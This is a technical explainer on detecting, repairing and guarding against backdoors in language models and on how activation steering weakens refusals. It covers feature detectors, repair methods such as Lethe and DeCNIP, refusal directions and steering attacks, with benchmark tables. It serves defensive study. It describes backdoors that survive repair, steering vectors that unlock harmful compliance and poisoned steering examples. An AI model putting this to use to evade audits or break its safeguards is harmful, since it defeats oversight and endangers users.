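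In the middle of the larger model, there were almost perfect detectors in the output of the attention part of the layer, in the output of its neurons, and in the residual stream, the running total to which both are added. Changing features gave useful control almost only in the residual stream. Setting selected features there to zero cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made 89% of ordinary prompts switch to French. In one test on the attention output, a feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding features made only 1% of ordinary prompts switch, and removing them did not reduce switching on triggered prompts.

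A feature can respond reliably to a trigger without being on the path that produces the behaviour, or it may become active too late to affect it. At the last layer, the features most associated with the French trigger mainly reflected that the model was already going to write French. Setting them to zero did not reduce the share of French answers, which went from 71% to 77%.

Suppressing a behaviour can also be easier than causing it. In one test, removing features completely stopped the switch to German, but adding them almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a feature just because adding it fails to produce the behaviour.

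*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the parts of attention that process these triggers substantially overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The backdoor therefore reuses ordinary parts of the model, so an auditor can't remove it as a separate module. Other backdoors may use other parts of a model, but the distinction between detection and control is likely to matter for them too. A part of the model that detects the trigger well could help raise an alarm, but switching it off might leave the backdoor working.

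Antoun and colleagues also tried to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, by removing it from the autoencoders' training text. They still found features with an F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German, but picking those features out of thousands required triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. In addition, where these autoencoders gave the most control over the language, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation nearly disabled the backdoor. Triggered prompts then led to French only 16% of the time and never to German, so an auditor who tested the model in that state could easily have concluded that it was clean.

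Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what topic or situation triggers it. They searched for directions that produced the behaviour and compared them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, sparse autoencoders are more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

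### When a search finds nothing

As with the weight detector, a clean result counts only against the kinds of backdoor that the method can find. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search, c the share of plausible backdoors that the method is able to find, and T its detection rate for those. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is:

p(1 − cT) / (1 − pcT)

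Suppose the hospital starts with a 10% suspicion and runs the memorisation scanner. If every plausible backdoor resembled the fixed-reply ones in the test, T would be 87.8% and c would be 1, and a clean result would lower the suspicion to about 1.3%. If only half did and the scanner missed all the others, the suspicion would fall only to about 5.9%. No experiment measures c, which depends on what an attacker would want from this particular model and how they could have planted a backdoor in it.

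Running a second method helps if it covers different backdoors. The scanner suits short strings that recur in poisoned fine-tuning data, and activation matching suits topics and situations that a broad set of prompts is likely to come near. Both could miss an arbitrary string that the model does not reproduce. They could also miss a behaviour that is common in everyday use, because the reference model would learn it too, although ordinary testing is more likely to catch it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

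The auditor should therefore report the methods used, the prompts and behaviours they covered, and the exact checkpoint examined. Claiming "no backdoor" would go beyond the evidence, but a later test can check or extend a narrower claim such as "no fixed-reply trigger found among the memorised text".

The search should also match the way the model will be used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger may be the name of a connected tool or a set of permissions. A checkpoint that passed every test in a chat window could therefore encounter its trigger for the first time inside the hospital's software. The auditor's test prompts should include that software's instructions, tool descriptions and typical records.

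## Removing a backdoor or rejecting the model

An operator who has found a backdoor, or can't rule one out, can replace the model with a trusted copy, try to repair it, or keep using it under tight limits. Replacement is preferable wherever a clean copy exists, because it discards every change the attacker made, including undiscovered ones, and a hash can confirm that the new file is the intended one. No comparable check exists for a repaired model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference paper, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

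### When to replace, repair or restrict a model

The hospital can go back to the original developer's release and fine-tune it on its own medical notes. If the suspicious change is in an adapter, it can detach the adapter. The stranger's version may have written better summaries, but the hospital can measure the difference by running both models on the same notes in an isolated system. The insurer has no weights to replace, but it can ask its provider to return to an earlier version, or it can switch to another model.

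Replacing the model helps only if the new copy is clean and stays clean. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would also be in the developer's release, and an intruder who still has a stolen password could alter the new file too. The hospital should cut off the attacker's access before installing the replacement and keep the suspect checkpoint offline for investigators.

Repair makes more sense when there is no clean version to go back to. Suppose a company spends months training its own model and then learns that one supplier's data was poisoned. If it saved checkpoints, it can restart from the last one from before it used that data. If it used the poisoned data from the beginning, it has to choose between repairing the model and training a new one.

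If an operator cannot replace or repair a model in time, tight limits on its use are suitable as long as its mistakes are easy to catch and reverse. The hospital might use the suspect model only for drafts that a clinician checks against the original notes, and give it no access to other systems. Microsoft accepts that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated, and recommends monitoring in production as one of several layers of defense. In *Watch the Weights*, monitoring a fine-tuned model for its strongest departures from the base model stopped up to 100% of attacks that used a backdoor to bypass safety training, with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The method requires the base model, so it is most useful to an operator who has a clean base model but cannot give up what the fine-tuning added.

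### Four kinds of repair

The simplest repair is further training on clean data, but the side effects it relies on, described earlier, do not always weaken the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. As a control, they continued training on ordinary web text, using about 84 million tokens if the control ran as long as their other repairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had no effect on the backdoors' success rates.

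Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. The traditional version, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean text, then fine-tunes the model to recover lost ability. It assumes that these neurons serve the backdoor, but some may serve rare, legitimate tasks.

A newer method, DeCNIP, is more selective. As *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* explains, it first searches for a short string that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string (a_trig) and without it (a_normal). For neurons with positive activations, it selects those that meet two conditions:

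a_trig − a_normal > η and (a_trig − a_normal) / a_normal > λ

The thresholds η and λ require the increase to be large both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's usual activity. In some parts of the layer, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then weakens or silences the selected neurons by multiplying their weights by a number that is at least 0 and less than 1.

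On six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, DeCNIP changed 0.1% of the neurons and cut attack success by more than 95%, while the models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary tests on average. The 95% is a relative reduction, so a backdoor that worked 70% of the time might still work up to 3.5% of the time, which matters if the trigger appears often. DeCNIP also searches only for triggers that unlock harmful answers, so it could easily miss a backdoor with another purpose.

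A third approach dilutes the backdoor by mixing in weights from a clean model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, considered a customer who sends a clean base model and training data to an outside company and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor. The customer fine-tunes the clean base on about 10% of the data and merges the result with the suspect model. In its simplest form, the merge is a weighted average:

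w_merged = t · w_clean + (1 − t) · w_suspect

The value t sets the clean model's share. Lethe normally moves between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. In one test on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, merging alone cut attack success from 100% to 12.9%, the definitions alone cut it only to 98.2%, and the two together cut it to 3.1%. Training took about 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for ordinary fine-tuning.

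Dilution relies on the two models sharing the useful behaviour but not the backdoor. However, anyone who can use Lethe already has a clean base model and a clean fine-tuned model, and could deploy the fine-tuned one instead. The paper's main comparison does not include that model on its own, so it doesn't show how much better the merged model is. Merging might preserve more of what the outside company's training added, but the customer would have to weigh this against the remaining risk.

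The fourth approach trains the model to resist harmful changes to its activations. A trigger has to change the activations in order to change the answer, so a defender can search for such a change directly without knowing the trigger. BEEAR, a 2024 method, repeats two steps. It finds a change d*, the same for every prompt, that makes the model misbehave, and then adjusts the weights w to reduce

L_safe(w, d*) + L_ordinary(w)

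The first term is high if the model misbehaves when d* is present, and the second is high if it does badly on ordinary tasks. BEEAR works if d* resembles the real trigger's effect inside the model. The defender also has to specify what counts as misbehaviour. CROW, a related method, disturbs the model's inputs during training and penalises abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. Similar training can help protect refusals against steering.

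### Comparing repairs on the same models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. It tests defences on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, using five data-poisoning attacks and two planted behaviours. When the trigger is present, the model either refuses harmless requests or obeys harmful ones, depending on which behaviour was planted. The table gives average attack success rates. A rise in perplexity here is a rough sign that the model has lost ability.

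| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Obeying harmful requests | Perplexity (refusal test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.7 |
| Quantization | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.6 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.7 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.9 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.7 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.7 |

CROW nearly eliminated the forced refusals without raising perplexity. Pruning also helped, but it raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9, which is roughly like choosing among twelve equally likely tokens instead of eight. None of the methods that change the weights had any useful effect on the backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training, which would offset any benefit.

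The 84.2% starting point for harmful requests comes from the benchmark's attack results. The defence results give 96.1%, but this is probably a copying error, because the five figures behind that average are identical to those for the sentiment classification task. The lower figure also fits Li and colleagues' remark that some defences made matters worse, whereas with 96.1% every defence appears to help a little.

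CleanGen did best on both behaviours, but it doesn't repair the model. It compares the model's token choices with those of a second model during generation and replaces suspicious ones, so the backdoor stays in the weights and works again if someone runs the model without CleanGen. With CleanGen, the backdoored models still obeyed 42.2% of the harmful requests that contained trigger text. The original Llama-2 model, which had no backdoor, obeyed about 26% of them, so CleanGen removed nearly three quarters of the increase that the backdoors caused.

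Chen and colleagues compared Lethe with eight other defences, including fine-tuning, fine-pruning and BEEAR. The next table shows four of their tests on models with 7 billion weights. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the score on clean inputs in brackets. The models sorted messages by emotion in the first two tests and held conversations in the last two.

| Model and backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | BEEAR | Lethe |
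|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, several trigger words needed together | 100% (91%) | 100% (93%) | 14% (79%) | 83% (90%) | 3% (93%) |
| Llama-2, direct edit to the weights | 100% (76%) | 4% (94%) | 26% (80%) | 5% (74%) | 4% (82%) |
| Llama-2, trigger spread over a conversation | 38% (95%) | 18.5% (96%) | 3.5% (93.5%) | 8.5% (92%) | 8% (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, trigger spread over a conversation | 75% (74%) | 55% (84%) | 85% (74%) | 26% (76%) | 16% (85%) |

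Lethe was the most consistent method. Across all the tests of edited weights, backdoors still succeeded an average of 2% of the time after Lethe, compared with 9% after BEEAR. For backdoors with several triggers or no trigger in the wording, the averages were 6% for Lethe and 30% for BEEAR. The other methods were less predictable. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated one backdoor in Llama-2 but had no effect on another. Fine-pruning gave the best result on the Llama-2 conversations, but the same kind of backdoor worked more often in DeepSeek-R1 after fine-pruning than before. An operator who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model contains can't predict which of these results they will get.

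Fine-tuning raised the edited Llama-2 model's clean score from 76% to 94%, probably because the clean data taught the task that the test measured. The higher score doesn't show that the model kept its other abilities.

### Attackers who prepare for the repair

An attacker who expects a particular repair can design the backdoor to survive it. Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against an attacker who knew about its merging step and altered the weights to counteract it. Lethe still reduced attack success to between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models, with clean scores of about 89% to 92%. But the adaptation raised the remaining attack success rate from 3.1% to 15.3% for Llama-2 and from 1.2% to 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The test covered only one adaptation of one attack, and another might be more effective.

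Clean fine-tuning has done worse against an attacker who prepares for it. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues described earlier, such an attacker's backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning. The figures above for fine-pruning, BEEAR and CROW come from attacks that were not adapted to those defences. DeCNIP's threat model also does not include attackers who prepare for pruning, so its 95% reduction may not hold against them.

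### Removing a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

An auditor who has found the trigger can repair the model more directly. Bouger and colleagues inserted the trigger into 1% of a set of web texts, kept the normal text after it, and trained the model on the result. This taught the model to ignore the trigger, and 20 training steps were largely enough to suppress the backdoor they targeted.

They also found that removing one backdoor could suppress others. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed text to capitals or lower case had the same effect. The control training did not, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. They then measured how much each repair changed the activations in different parts of the model. The results suggest that a repair also suppresses another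 backdoor when its pattern of changes is close to the one needed to remove that backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, Locphylax, which does not require the defender to know the attacker's trigger. They planted known backdoors in an already compromised model, which brought its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors closer together, and then trained the model to give normal answers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and ordinary performance stayed within 0.5% of the original.

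An average can hide a type of backdoor that the method fails to remove. In Bouger and colleagues' experiment, two backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, and removing other types left them working nearly 100% of the time. The memorisation scanner in the previous section works best on backdoors with fixed replies. An auditor could therefore use the scanner to find these backdoors, remove them directly, and then use planted backdoors against other types, although nobody has tested this combination.

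### Trying to steer a backdoor off

In the November 2026 experiment *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. They first used a general direction based on six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting sleeper agents. This direction can be built without knowing the trigger, but it worked no better than random directions.

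Random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction can stop a backdoor by disrupting the whole model. If the chosen direction does no better than random ones, there is no evidence that it acts on the backdoor specifically. Harabor and colleagues found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. Anthropic's probes could still work as detectors, because a direction can reveal that a backdoor is active without controlling it, as with the language-switching features in the previous section.

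A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. A user who knew it could also train the model to ignore it, as Bouger and colleagues did.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice test may need only one correct letter, while a written answer needs hundreds of good token choices in a row. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer would be sound 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time. Real damage is unlikely to be this regular, but the example shows why the hospital should judge a steered or repaired model on complete summaries.

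### Why a low attack success rate does not prove removal

The obvious test after a repair is to try the known trigger again. If the trigger fails every time, its success rate is low but not necessarily zero. With no successes in n independent attempts, the upper end of an exact 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is about 3.6% for 100 attempts and 0.4% for 1,000. More attempts can narrow the interval, but it applies only to that trigger and the kind of prompt tested.

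The model may also respond to other triggers. Repair can disable the exact string the tester used but leave a variant working, and in "Sleeper Agents" some training against bad behaviour made models better at recognising the precise trigger. An attacker may also have planted a second backdoor, which the test would miss. In Bouger and colleagues' experiment, testing only the removed trigger could have missed a fixed-sentence backdoor that still worked almost every time.

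Even if no known trigger still works, the repair may have suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model learned. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a similar problem with unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They did not study backdoor repair, but both kinds of training often reward a model for no longer showing a behaviour, and a model can stop showing it without losing the underlying ability.

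Later training can strengthen whatever remains of a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) studied agents based on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that had acquired a tendency to call an attacker's tool through poisoned fine-tuning. Right after that fine-tuning, the attack success rate was at most 0.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no tampering with its data or rewards, raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on a separate evaluation.

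The tool could return correct answers, so calling it earned the model more reward, and reinforcement learning made the model call it more often. Zhan and colleagues may have seen little change when they put backdoored coding models through reinforcement learning because their planted command had no obvious way to improve the models' scores. Zhang had not repaired the models first, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a repaired backdoor returns. But it shows that a success rate can rise from close to zero to very high, even if nobody tampers with the later training.

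Traditional guard models did not flag the mechanism, and only 4.5% of the cases flagged by language-model auditors were correct. Zhang recommends monitoring a model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning.

A repaired model needs a wider test than the one that exposed the backdoor. The operator should try variants of the trigger, repeat the search for other triggers, and check the model's written output as well as its benchmark scores. Further training, even on clean data, produces a new checkpoint, so the operator should rerun the tests before deploying it.

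## How activation steering changes a model's behaviour

A model whose weights pass every check can still behave differently when it runs, because someone may be steering its activations. Steering can weaken the model's refusals even when it is meant for something ordinary, such as setting the model's tone or language without more training.

### Steering a model into Spanish

Suppose the hospital wants its model to answer in Spanish. An engineer takes a set of questions, each with one answer in Spanish and one in English, runs all these texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector v is the difference between two averages:

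v = (mean activation on the Spanish texts) − (mean activation on the English texts)

Both sets of texts answer the same questions, so most of what they share cancels out and v mainly reflects the language. If the Spanish answers were all about diabetes and the English ones all about fractures, v would also push the model towards diabetes.

While the model runs, the software adds the vector to each token's activation h at the chosen layer:

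h' = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the activation is pushed towards Spanish, and a negative α pushes it away. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the Spanish average is (2, 5, 1) and the English average is (2, 1, 3), then the difference, v, is (0, 4, −2). With α at 0.5, adding αv changes an activation of (1, 2, 3) to (1, 4, 2). The later layers then compute with the new numbers as if the earlier layers had produced them.

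The engineer has to find a suitable layer and strength, α, by trial. Steering at one of the last layers leaves the model little computation in which to use the change. A small α may have no visible effect, and a very large one can turn the answers into nonsense. Activations are larger in some models and layers than in others, so a value of α that barely affects one model may be too strong for another.

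The software can steer every request or only some of them, and can stop at any time. Steering does not change the checkpoint, so comparing the checkpoint's hash with the publisher's cannot detect it.

### Who can steer

Whoever controls the running model can steer it. As noted earlier, an ordinary API customer, who can only send prompts, cannot.

One exception was a public API from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. It let customers steer Llama-3.1-8B by strengthening labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler parts. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) used the API to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity", which a company might reasonably want for its marketing text. With the service's default settings, the model then complied with several harmful requests. An operator that offers such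 a control has to treat every customer as having write access to the activations.

### Early steering and the refusal direction

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced a method called activation addition. One of their steering vectors was the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". They first steered GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and then repeated the experiments on a Llama model with 13 billion weights.

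A vector made from one pair of texts also picks up accidental differences between them. Nina Panickssery and colleagues reduced this problem with contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of an answer that shows the trait and the other with the letter of an answer that does not. The researchers read the activations at the answer letter, where the two texts differ.

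In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the same kind of subtraction to refusals. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and found one direction in each that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing that direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The abliterated models described earlier have a similar change built permanently into their weights.

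These interventions are strong evidence that the direction affects refusals, because the model's refusals changed when the researchers changed the direction. But they do not show that it is the only direction with that effect.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of subtracting averages, they started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and erasing it prevented them. They found several directions that worked, and whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

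r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Any mixture of the basic directions therefore also controls refusal, provided none of them enters with a minus sign.

Two perpendicular directions in a model's activations are not necessarily independent. Changing one can alter the other's effect, because later layers combine the activations in ways that the angle between the directions at one layer does not capture. A steering vector can therefore be perpendicular to a known refusal direction and still affect refusals.

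Recognising harm and refusing to help seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different tokens of the prompt. Under some jailbreaks, a model represented the request as harmful but still answered it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses. Some concerned dangerous requests, while others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

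Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

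The 2024 finding is still a good guide to how easily someone can turn refusals up or down. It is a less complete account of what makes a model refuse, which matters when researchers try to explain why unrelated steering weakens refusals.

### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues first steered Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, in random directions and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but with 1% to 13% when steered, depending on the model. Another language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. When people checked 100 answers that it had labelled harmful, they agreed with 94 of the labels.

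Some of this damage occurred at steering strengths that left the model otherwise capable. With moderate steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with an average of 4.6% of requests across 1,000 random directions, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. An operator who checked only the MMLU score would have missed the problem. Compliance also varied widely by topic, at 13% for requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% for those seeking sexual content.

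The researchers then steered with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, which is closer to how people steer in practice. Of these, 817 made Llama comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 with at least five. The first figure makes the features look more dangerous than they were, because their average success rate was 4.6%, or four to five requests in 100. The features were also no more dangerous than random directions when judged by the second figure, since 387 of the 1,000 random directions made Llama comply with at least five requests, although the two tests steered different layers.

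The most harmful feature, which broke 35 requests, represented modal verbs such as "may" and "could", so its label would not suggest a safety problem.

A vector that made a model comply with one harmful request often failed on others, which makes vectors hard to screen. If a vector makes a model comply with 5% of harmful requests, a test with ten randomly chosen harmful requests has only about a 40% chance of producing at least one compliant response (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 requests.

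Someone who steers a model to break it can do much better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues made an attack vector that caused the 70-billion-parameter Llama to comply with 50.4% of requests they had not used to make the vector. They needed to be able to steer the model and read its answers, but did not need access to its weights. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker can also poison the examples used to make a vector that other people will use, which the next section discusses.

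### Steering towards a trait

The 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, which supplied the earlier example of "self-awareness" steering weakening Qwen 14B's refusals, used contrastive vectors for nine traits. The researchers steered six Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models at several strengths, with and without two simple jailbreak wordings. The largest changes in attack success, compared with no steering, were an increase of 57 percentage points and a decrease of 50, which their summary writes as 57% and 50%.

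Both figures are extremes from well over a hundred combinations of model, trait and wording. Steering changed the success rate of plainly worded requests by an average of only 1.5 to 4.2 points across all traits and strengths, depending on the model. With jailbreak wording, the average change ranged from 1.4 points in the smallest model to 20.6 in Qwen 14B. These averages count increases and decreases alike, so they measure how much steering changed the success rate, not how much it weakened refusals.

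The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, perhaps because both could make a model more compliant, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect. Vectors that made the models safer against attacks could also make them less useful. One sharply increased the share of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused.

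Within the Qwen family, steering tended to affect larger models more, but the trend was uneven. With one jailbreak wording, the average shift was 20.6 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and 12.7 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the audit's benchmark scores changed little, as in the experiments with random directions.

### Steering for convenience

A developer may steer a model for every customer, so an attacker could benefit from the steering without access to the activations. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, with an attacker who could only send prompts. They made one vector to stop the models refusing harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.

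Both vectors worked as intended. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on a formatting test, and the compliance vector reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests, though only slightly, from 2% to 0%. But both vectors also made the models less safe. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2 with the JSON vector and from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3 with the compliance vector.

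The JSON result is more important because a preference for JSON has no obvious connection to refusing. The compliance vector, by contrast, was always likely to weaken refusals of harmful requests too, because the researchers made it by finding a direction that separates refusing from complying and reversing it.

Steering also helped an automated attack that rewrites its prompts until one succeeds. Against Llama-2, the attack worked 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

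### Why unrelated steering weakens refusals

Li and colleagues think the cause is geometric. If a steering vector points partly against the refusal direction, adding it also pushes the model away from refusing. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating a vector's effect on attack success to its cosine with the refusal direction:

change in attack success per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r) + error

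A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing towards refusal made attacks less successful. With one jailbreak wording, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the five models larger than 3 billion weights, but almost none in the smallest model. The relationship did appear in the smallest model with the other wording and with plain requests, so size alone does not explain the exception.

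This is strong evidence for a link, but each line is fitted to only nine vectors. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 in Qwen 7B. With nine points, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.98 to −0.66, so the share of variation explained could be anywhere from about 43% to 97%.

A more direct test is to remove the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction and steer with what remains. In the five larger models, this reduced the effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25%, whereas it should have eliminated the effect if overlap with that direction were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors may also overlap with other directions that control refusal, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. Either could explain why the cosine predicts the effect well even though removing the overlap reduces it only a little.

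Korznikov and colleagues, however, compared their 30 most harmful features with a known refusal direction and rejected simple overlap as the main cause. The average cosine was 0.027, which is close to no overlap, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A push as long as the activation itself would move it along the refusal direction by only about 3% of its length. They also found that steering late layers had much less effect than steering early or middle ones, and suggest that steering disrupts the computation that leads to a refusal before that computation is complete.

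The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The audit used vectors for human traits, which may well overlap with refusal, while *The Rogue Scalpel* used random directions and features for concepts such as modal verbs. The audit could also detect vectors that strengthened refusals. Korznikov and colleagues could not, because their models started with a compliance rate of 0%, which could not fall any further. Perpendicular directions can still interact, so a cosine near zero rules out direct overlap with one refusal direction but not every effect on refusal. Running both kinds of vector through the same models, with the same requests and scoring, would be a better test of the two explanations, but none of these studies did this.

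*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two members of the audit team, makes overlap with the standard refusal direction look less important. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards three traits and tested them with plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering without the refusal direction |
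|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

Removing the refusal direction from the vectors undid about 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but only about 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama. Li and Kasneci used optimisation to find a different direction that accounted for most of the damage. The next section explains how they used it for repair.

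Steering Llama in either direction also made it less safe. With one jailbreak wording, steering towards the traits raised attack success by 26.5 points, and steering equally strongly away from them raised it by 6.8 points. If the vectors worked only by pushing against a single refusal direction, reversing them should have strengthened refusals. The result fits better with a general disturbance to the model, perhaps combined with some overlap between the vectors and the refusal direction.

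Xiong and colleagues propose a third explanation, that steering changes how the answer starts. A model usually begins a refusal within its first few tokens, and each later token depends on those before it. If steering makes "Sure" or an opening JSON bracket more likely than "Sorry", the model may go on to comply. They found that steering changed token probabilities most at the first few tokens, especially after harmful requests. This explanation is compatible with the other two, because the vector could have this effect whether it overlapped with refusal or disturbed it in some other way.

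Some of the steered answers that Korznikov and colleagues collected opened with a disclaimer, and in one the model even said it would not write the scam email the user had asked for. The harmful material still followed. A test that searches only the opening words for signs of refusal would have marked such an answer as safe.

Xiong and colleagues also report that steering made the model's activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. They compressed the activations to two dimensions and drew a line between the two groups. After steering, about 60% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side. This is weaker evidence, because compressing thousands of dimensions into two can distort the distances between points. A probe on the full activations would be more convincing.

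The dispute affects how much an operator can rely on a quick geometric check, which measures the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction. A strongly negative cosine is a reason for suspicion. But a cosine near zero does not show that a vector is safe, since all of the most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* would have passed the check.

### How far the results extend

All these experiments used open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot normally steer a closed one. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, and many date from 2023 or 2024. The leading commercial models have different training and more safeguards, so the percentages may not apply to them.

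*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3.5-27B produced harmful behaviour on a range of tests where the unsteered model had shown almost none. The steering vectors came from copies of the model fine-tuned on narrow datasets such as insecure code. The experiment shows that a more recent model is also vulnerable to a harmful vector, but it doesn't measure the effect of a benign one.

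The hospital's situation is much closer to the experiments because it runs an open-weight model of a similar size. Its Spanish vector may be unsafe even though the goal is harmless. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a feature for Portuguese, the model switched to Portuguese as intended but also complied with a harmful request that it had refused without steering.

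## Protecting a model against harmful steering

An operator that steers its own model can choose which vectors the software loads and test the steered model before anyone relies on it. It may also not need steering. The hospital could instruct its model to answer in Spanish, and Li and colleagues cite work that questions whether steering has real advantages over prompting. If the hospital still wants to steer, it should inspect each vector as carefully as it does a checkpoint.

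### Making, signing and loading a vector

The safest steering vector is one the hospital makes itself. The hospital already has the model's weights, and making a vector takes little data. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026) made vectors for Spanish, French, lower-case text and bold text from 20 pairs of texts each, and most of them worked.

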